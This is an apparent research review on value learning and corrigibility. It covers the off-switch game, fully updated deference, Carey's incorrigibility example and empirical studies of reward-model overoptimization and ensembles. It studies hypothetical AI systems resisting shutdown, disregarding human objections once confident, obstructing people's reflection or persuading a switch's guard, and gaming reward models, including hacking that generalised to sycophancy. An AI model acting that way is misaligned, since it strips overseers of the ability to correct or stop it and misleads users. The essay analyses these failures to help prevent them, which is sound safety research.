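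The gaps may not show up in the usual tests of a learned reward, because those tests average over the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose a reward model predicts the household's scores perfectly except for one kind of plan, which it rates 10 when the household would give it 0. If that plan makes up one in a thousand of the training examples, the model's average error is only 0.01 points. But a robot that maximises the predicted score may choose that plan every evening, and the model's average error on the chosen plans is then 10 points. If a good plan would have scored 9, the robot's regret is 9 points an evening.

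To be sure that the error is below one point on any plan this rare, the designers would need an average error below 0.001. Even an average error of zero wouldn't guarantee this for a plan that never appears in the data. Training several reward models on the same examples won't necessarily reveal the error, because they may all make it.

### Whether V has to be on the list

In a comment on Demski's post, Armstrong answered the realizability problem by defining human preferences as the result of a procedure that uses normative assumptions to turn observations of people into a utility function. The correct preferences are then among the hypotheses by definition, as long as the hypotheses include everything the procedure could produce. Armstrong accepted that the set of hypotheses would have to be enormous.

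Demski thought a learner might have to do without such a large list in practice. He expected a more robust procedure to come from theories of learning that don't assume realizability, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function. But he said he might not have fully absorbed Armstrong's idea. The definition guarantees that the formal target T is on the list, but whether T matches V depends on the normative assumptions. If those are wrong, the learner will converge on the wrong preferences, and nothing in its data will correct it.

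Another reply is that V doesn't need to be on the list if some hypothesis objects wherever V would. Suppose that for every plan *a*, at least one hypothesis *h* gives it a score no higher than V does. If a worst-case planner chooses the plan *a*\*, then

$$V(a^*) \;\geq\; \min_h h(a^*) \;=\; \max_a \min_h h(a)$$

The true value of the chosen plan is then at least as high as the score the planner was sure of.

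Suppose V is again *x* + 2*y*, with 20 units to share, and the learner considers only 2*x* and 3*y*. Neither hypothesis equals V, but the lower of the two never exceeds it. The worst-case planner picks *x* = 12 and *y* = 8, which scores 24 under both hypotheses and 28 under V, up from the starting value of 22. A planner that averaged the hypotheses, with 70 percent of the weight on 2*x*, would put everything into *x* and score 20 under V.

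In the same comment, Armstrong argued that a learner doesn't have to foresee every future problem if it has some way of recognising a problem when it arises. This is easier for designers than writing down V, because a hypothesis can give a plan a low score for crude or wrong reasons and still protect people from it.

For every bad plan that the search can reach, including those nobody has imagined, the list still needs at least one hypothesis that scores the plan low. If the learner considers only 2*x* and 3*x*, both give a score of at least 40 to the plan that leaves nothing for *y*, so neither rules it out. Designers can add hypotheses to close such gaps, but each one can also rule out good plans by scoring them low, and the worst-case planner will choose the remaining plan whose lowest score is highest.

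## What happens when the system has nothing more to learn from people

People may not know which hypothesis is missing from a learner's list, but they can often see that something is going wrong. A household that finds its robot carrying the furniture into the street can shout "stop" without knowing what hypotheses the robot has. The order only helps if the robot obeys. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disobey, because it usually can't achieve the goal after being switched off. A value learner may have a reason to obey, because an order to stop is evidence about what people want.

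### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this situation to a single decision. A robot can take some action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

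Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows the action's value and allows it only when it is good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains four points by leaving its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The tidying robot gained from asking its owner a question for the same reason.

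Waiting can be worth more than acting at once only if the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the switch let the action through at random with probability *q*, waiting would be worth 2*q*, which is never more than the 2 points from acting at once.

The robot's incentive to wait also shrinks as it becomes more certain. Suppose its belief about the action's value *v* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human allows an action of value *v* with probability π(*v*). The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is then

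$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(v)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's approval rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess (event C) at random. If the human never errs and the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 2, the gain from deferring to her is about 3.1 points when the standard deviation σ is 10, but only 0.008 when σ is 1.

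### Teaching and learning

The off-switch game is a simple case of the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone who behaves as if it weren't there. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to specify those goals separately.

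In one example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if she does that while the robot watches, it might conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

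After her turn, the robot gets no more evidence about her preferences, so it simply acts on its average estimate.

### When people answer wrongly

People sometimes approve bad actions and reject good ones. If the human in the first example errs at rate *e*, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

A robot is considering an action worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. If the action is good with probability *p* and the human misjudges it with probability *e*, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting for the human's decision is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The robot prefers waiting as long as it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. At *p* = 0.6, for example, both options are worth 2 when *e* = 0.4, and the robot does better by acting at once if *e* is higher.

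| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain about what people want gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does worse by deferring to one who makes mistakes. Refusing to defer can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

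Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces a robot's value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Even a small chance of error in a person's answers can be enough to make a robot stop deferring to them. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes Rob, an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she will approve the booking with probability 0.9, and the bookings she approves will be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving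 herself about what she wants. If the answer Rob receives is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε passes about 1.2 percent.

Asking here means doing whatever Alice says. If Rob could instead hear her answer for free and then decide for itself, it would never expect to lose by listening. But this value of information supports only a much weaker form of deference, because it gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, not necessarily to obey her. Suppose ε is 2 percent and Alice says no. Rob becomes 84 percent sure that she would dislike the hotel but still books it, because it expects her to gain 45 if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't.

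Neth grants that ignoring Alice is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers can't specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

Caution can also weaken the incentive to learn. Neth notes that agents that give special weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. If there were any chance that the human would approve a bad action, a worst-case planner in the off-switch game would switch itself off without asking. That is harmless when switching off is safe, but the planner gets no benefit from what the human knows.

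### When the human knows less than the machine

Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

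| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2.

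Garber and colleagues proved that if a human knows everything the machine knows, nothing is lost by always letting her decide. They also proved that a machine that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her, even if neither knows the full situation. The results between these extremes are less intuitive, because giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the machine defer less often under the best policy.

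### Fully updated deference

A value learner is built to learn what people know about T, so it may eventually have nothing more to learn from them. Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem "fully updated deference". Suppose people want to switch off an uncertain system because they know something about T that it doesn't. The system might agree that deferring to them would be better than following its current plan. But it can do better still by learning what they know and then carrying on without them.

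*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with another office-supplies example. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group founded by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on the off-switch game and the cooperative model. An AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and it starts making blue paperclips. Its programmer shouts "no" and lunges for the off switch. The AI now considers the other two hypotheses equally likely. In the table, 1 is the best possible score by T, and the 0.7 is invented.

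| What the AI does next | Score if T favours red paperclips | Score if T favours yellow staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes yellow staples | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stays on, finds out which is right and makes it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After people switch the AI off, they pursue V, which includes a fair amount of whatever T favours, along with many other things. That outcome is better than acting on any guess the AI could make now, so if the last row weren't an option, the AI would let people switch it off. But the last row is better by T than being switched off, even though the resulting world may be terrible by V. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist before it has learned anything.

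Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognised the gap in their model, in which the robot learns only from the human's use of the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act.

Yudkowsky's example of the final stage is a system whose designers have defined T in terms of human brains. At first the system knows little about brains and is unsure of T, so if someone warns it not to kill the cat, it treats the warning as evidence about T. Later it can scan a brain in complete detail, which settles T. Giving people heroin ranks highest under T as the designers defined it, because heroin is what people's brains most want. People shout "stop", but the system already knows everything about brains that T depends on, so the shout doesn't change its estimate of T.

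T was wrong from the start. The system's uncertainty happened to keep it away from heroin, and the scan removed that uncertainty. Something similar can happen before the system is completely certain. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that a plan is good, and it believes that people object to 99 percent of bad plans but also to 1 percent of good ones. An objection lowers its confidence only to about 91 percent. If a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, the system still goes ahead.

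### Uncertainty that never goes away

Uncertainty that the system can resolve will eventually stop protecting people, so designers might instead try to choose a T that even a very capable system could never become sure of. But if no observation can help settle T, people's protests can't either, and the system has no reason to listen to them. It is then in the same position as the robot whose switch was operated by lightning. It averages over the hypotheses it can't tell apart and pursues that average like any fixed goal.

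Yudkowsky considered a compromise in which people's behaviour reveals little about which hypothesis about their values is right but leads to fairly good results under all of them. He expected that a capable system could usually find a plan that was better under every hypothesis, and would then not need people. Designers could also make the system extremely cautious whenever it was unsure. If it then refused to do almost anything, they would be tempted to relax the caution in cases that looked safe, and a strong search could exploit any mistake in how they defined "safe".

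People want a system that doubts its own way of learning. It would have to believe that its conclusions about T might be wrong even after considering all the evidence, including people's attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky thought this might require a new idea about how to represent such doubt.

### A mistake the system can't learn about

A system can also ignore people because of an ordinary programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the human's advice helps the robot learn which. But in 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

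When θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot values it at 54. When θ is 0, it values the action at 2. It prefers the risky action either way, so learning about θ can't change its choice. It loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, which lowers its average by 2.5, more than it can earn in any game.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the order to use it. Carey then tried several repairs:

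| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to shut down when told to | Works, with an average of 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the situation in which people can give the order |
| Also give it a large reward for shutting down | Even a robot without the error shuts down and achieves nothing |
| Instead, give it the reward it would have expected from carrying on | Works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if it gains a little |

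These failures resemble the series of patches in Yudkowsky's happiness example. The earlier theorems don't rule them out, because those theorems cover only robots with correct beliefs about the reward. Carey argued that an off switch is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere.

### Does the system stop deferring only when it is right?

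*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports Russell's reply to Yudkowsky, which is that the system would let itself be switched off. It would start with a weak prior over what people might want and converge gradually as it gathered evidence. If the prior includes V, what people actually want, and the system interprets people correctly, it can become confident only by converging on V. It would therefore stop deferring only when it was right, and people would then have no reason to switch it off.

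Russell also rejected the complaint that learning values merely moves the problem to the design of the learning rule. He compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method that provably works is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a good learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human values, and that a perfect rule would produce a system people could safely leave in charge. He objected that under an imperfect rule, the system would still prefer to learn what it can and then pursue the wrong goal.

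Russell's argument is therefore strongest when people least need an off switch. A learner with the wrong model of people can become very confident in the wrong values, as the robot did when it watched its owner search for his passport. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system based on the cooperative model will shut down when it should, but only under demanding conditions. For example, the system must know what the human has observed, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

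A better reason for a capable system to keep listening is that people haven't finished working out what they want. Suppose the designers define T as what people would conclude after careful reflection, rather than what they want now. The system then has a reason to avoid irreversible changes while people think. For example, a permanent change might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and people might need a year to find out which. Waiting lets the system skip the change if it turns out to be bad, which gives an expected value of 6 before subtracting any loss from the delay. If the delay loses one point, waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting now.

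This reason holds only until the system can predict where people's reflection will lead, as it could in Armstrong's example about population ethics. The system might also influence what people conclude. Neth worries that Rob's proposals could change Alice's preferences, and that Rob might have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Armstrong's defence of averaging dealt only with a robot that can't learn anything more about its reward. If the robot can learn, it is almost always worse to simply optimise the most likely hypothesis or the average. Armstrong agreed. The cases in which averaging sacrifices V therefore show what a learner may do once it has no useful questions left to ask, but not that it would do so earlier. Protection depends on people noticing and correcting a faulty T before the system reaches that point.

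### A separate guarantee

Armstrong's "fuzziness" would remain even after the system had nothing more to learn from people. But Wei Dai suspected that a fuzzy system would be safe only because people could correct it, and in the comments under Armstrong's proposal he explained why it might resist correction. If people resolved their doubts about their own values, those values would differ from the system's fuzzy ones, and people would want to change its goal or shut it down. The system would therefore have a reason to obstruct their thinking.

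Armstrong replied that he hadn't been trying to design a correctable system. He wanted one whose uncertainty was broad enough to include a decent version of V, and that wouldn't behave too badly. That may be a reasonable aim, but it leaves people without a remedy if that uncertainty doesn't cover something they care about.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to guarantee correction that don't rely on the system's uncertainty. One approach requires an agent to refer unfamiliar decisions to a human mentor. Carey suggested a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. The system would need to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it.

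*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal argument for separating safety from the task. No single reward function makes an agent meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction across the class of problems in which it can shut itself down or rewire its own reward to a level higher than it could otherwise earn. The paper proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after ruling out actions that violate the safety rewards. A large gain on the task then can't outweigh even a small loss on safety.

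Under such a design, the off switch should still work after the system has nothing left to learn about T. But designers must also specify the safety rewards, including what counts as interfering with the switch. If their definition covers cutting the switch's wires but not persuading the person who guards it not to press it, the system can earn every safety reward and still avoid being switched off.

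## What uncertainty estimates achieve in trained reward models

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models. A trained reward model is an estimate U, and training a language model on its scores is a search for answers with a high U. If uncertainty protects against loopholes, several reward models that sometimes disagree should be harder to exploit than a single one. To check this, researchers need to know how good the answers really are throughout training, and asking people each time would be very expensive.

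In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to score pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers were getting better.

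The gold model is itself a proxy for people. It defines the formal target T in these experiments, so the researchers could measure how far U departs from T, but not how far T departs from V. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that reproduced the human ratings would also have given the hand a high score.

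### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy's scores determine which one to keep. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. With the original model's gold score set at zero, the score followed these curves:

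$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Loosely, α determines how fast the gold score climbs and β how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5. At *d* = 5 the gold score is back at zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's, even though the proxy's scores are still rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks and then falls at larger values of *d*.

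The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Its accuracy there is better evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

The optimiser's curse explains why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy's. But independent errors that are normal or bounded can't make a normally distributed gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may give higher scores for length alone, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after this stops making them better.

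Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. It had less to gain because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same *d*. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but the researchers tried only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate a reward model.

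Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well too. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model, so it again measured success with a proxy for human judgement.

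### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. To build one, developers typically train *k* reward models on the same comparisons and vary only the random numbers that set each model's starting point and the order of the data. Each model *i* then gives an answer a score *Rᵢ*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

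$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The mean is Dewey's weighted average with equal weights, and the minimum is worst-case planning with the reward models as the hypotheses. The penalised score subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, where the variance measures how much the models disagree and the developers choose λ.

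Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a language model with 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single proxy by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Optimising the ensemble's minimum or penalised score led to no over-optimisation, even at *n* = 12,500. Optimising the mean score did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average.

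The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalised score reduced over-optimisation, but the researchers had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent it completely. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the final result.

With noisy labels, the reward models also came to disagree more during training. The variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on the mean, but by only about 20 percent when it trained on the penalised score. Training on the mean had moved the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. An uncertainty estimate therefore works as intended for errors that differ from one reward model to another.

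### Errors that every model makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would be too similar. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text before it sees any preferences. They therefore pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size.

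These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with people about 71 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43 percent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26 percent if they didn't. The comparisons used for training hadn't determined how to score unusual answers, and differences in pretraining affected how each model scored them.

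An ensemble can use these differences. The next table shows results for training a chat assistant by reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, where each ensemble averages its members' scores. A smaller penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point. The scores in the table come from a larger reward model trained on the same kind of human comparisons. Like a gold model, this larger model is a proxy for people.

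| Penalty for moving away | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With little optimisation, the ensembles made almost no difference. With more, the score fell first for the single reward model, then for the ensemble with shared pretraining. The ensemble with different pretraining reached the highest peak and declined last, but its score had also started to fall by the last row. Reward models of 3 billion parameters did much better, and the scores kept rising throughout this range.

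In best-of-64 sampling with the largest reward models, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the original model 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent with an ensemble of reward models that shared pretraining and 90 percent with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These gains are much smaller than the headline figures from Coste and colleagues.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that about half of the assistant's answers were lists after training with the ensemble. In the assistant's preference data, only about 8 percent of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. After training, Reddit summaries were twice as long and copied much more from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles prevented none of this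 because their members all gave such answers high scores.

A little algebra explains why disagreement can't reveal an error of this kind. Suppose model *i* scores an answer as

$$R_i = V + b + e_i$$

where *b* is an error that all the models share and *eᵢ* is the model's own error. The difference between any two scores is *eᵢ* − *eⱼ*, so *b* cancels out and has no effect on the variance. The mean and the minimum both contain the whole of *b*. Adding more models makes their own errors average out, but *b* stays the same however many there are.

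The following scores are invented. One exploitative answer relies on an error in a single model, and the other on an error in all three.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
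| Overrated by all three | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the ordinary answer above the one that only Model 1 overrates. But all three rules give the top rank to the answer that every model overrates. A larger λ wouldn't help, because the models disagree even less about this answer than about the ordinary one. The search therefore picks an overrated answer with low estimated uncertainty, as it did for the agent that had recorded too little noise for a few bad actions.

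According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Optimisation moves a language model towards these distant examples, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers expect other uncertainty estimates to have the same weakness if they don't account for how far an answer is from the training data.

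The difference between the two studies probably comes largely from their labels. Labels that are wrong at random don't consistently favour long answers or lists, so they may lead different models to make different mistakes. Human preferences can contain consistent patterns that every model picks up and exaggerates. An experiment with a gold model can also hide shared errors. If the gold model overrates long answers as much as the proxies do, the experiment counts longer answers as an improvement.

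Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this problem in their own work. They detected more reward hacking when they switched from their first evaluator to PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the same preference data.

### Retraining on the new answers

If a language model learns to exploit a reward model, developers can collect judgements on its latest answers, train a new reward model and try again. This is like repeatedly patching the machine built to make people happy, except that each patch consists of examples instead of a prohibition. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the results of four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

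In each round, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences. The researchers trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a language model with 410 million parameters against it. They repeated most versions eight times with different random seeds.

Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, presumably because the old ones help keep earlier loopholes closed while the new ones deal with the latest.

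Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. The average scores also made the proxies look better than they were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch grew again in every round as the language model moved far from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues had predicted something like these diminishing returns. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up, splitting the training into *k* rounds raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, and going from three to four adds 0.29β*d*. The gain comes only from reducing the fall that β describes, so retraining does not reduce the ordinary noise reflected in α. The comparison is loose because the distances did not add up in the later study's best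 version, which restarted from the original language model in each round.

Restarting mattered because a new reward model did not reliably undo what a language model had already learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest language model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new versions worked better, but the worst cases still did not recover. Developers who restart avoid this problem but lose anything useful the language model had learned.

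With proxies of 70 million parameters, combining the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging the models' scores and taking their minimum both did substantially better, and came close to pooling all the data.

The experiment leaves out an important difficulty, which is that human annotators may not notice when an answer is bad. The gold model always labels answers correctly by its own standard, so the new comparisons provide evidence against a loophole as soon as it appears in them. If human annotators prefer a confident but wrong answer, another round of retraining will reinforce the mistake, just as each sincere rating of 10 for the photograph encouraged the tidying robot to hide things behind the sofa.

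### More recent methods

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computing power. Pretraining each one separately takes far more. Researchers have therefore tried ensembles that need less computation because the models share most of a network and differ only in their output layers or in small added modules. In its survey of these methods, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the added modules protected better against reward hacking than separate output layers did. This fits the results on pretraining, since models that share more of their network are likely to share more of their errors.

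A Bayesian reward model assigns probabilities to the possible scores of each answer. It may seem that this would automatically make training cautious, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the opposite under one common interpretation of reinforcement learning, in which an answer with reward *r* is good with probability proportional to e^(*r*/β). Here β is the weight on staying close to the original model. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of

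$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Suppose β is 1 and an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or −2. The average is −1, but the effective reward is about −0.57, so training would favour this answer over one with a certain reward of −0.8. The same paper also derives a cautious formula, whose result lies between the average and the worst case, and here it gives about −1.43. Both formulas use the same beliefs, so the caution must come from the rule developers choose for acting on them.

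Several recent methods build in such a rule or try to remove particular errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers a reward when the reward model is unsure of it or when human annotations are inconsistent. This uses more information than an ensemble's variance does, but it can lower a reward only when one of these signs of doubt is present. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, target systematic biases such as a preference for length or style. Their model builds each score from a sparse set of non-negative components to suppress misleading correlations in the data. They report that it substantially reduces over-optimisation.

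Another approach is to look for shared errors before training a language model, instead of waiting for the model to exploit them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate answers that exploit a reward model, then adds them to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and led to better language models. This is again patching, and it can only help with answers that something in the process identifies as bad. If another reward model is used to identify them, it may make the same error as the first.

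*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested adversarially trained reward models on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The language models trained with them tended to move less from their starting points. A language model acting as judge also tended to prefer their answers, so the smaller movement may not simply mean that they had learned less. Increasing adversarial training from medium to high strength reduced the movement further without a statistically significant change in the judge's preferences.

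In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to detect exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity. The detector could catch some errors that the scores alone don't reveal. They found that a detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, so it had learned something more general than a list of known tricks. The exploits also generalised, as a model that had learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded it for flattering or agreeing with users.

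There may also be a limit to what any of these methods can extract from a given set of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. They proved that the average gain Δ over the original model satisfies

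$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit is still only 5.2σ. It applies however developers use the comparisons, so within this model no ensemble or Bayesian method can exceed it. Real reward models might do better, because they can generalise to answers unlike any in their data, which the assumption of independence rules out.

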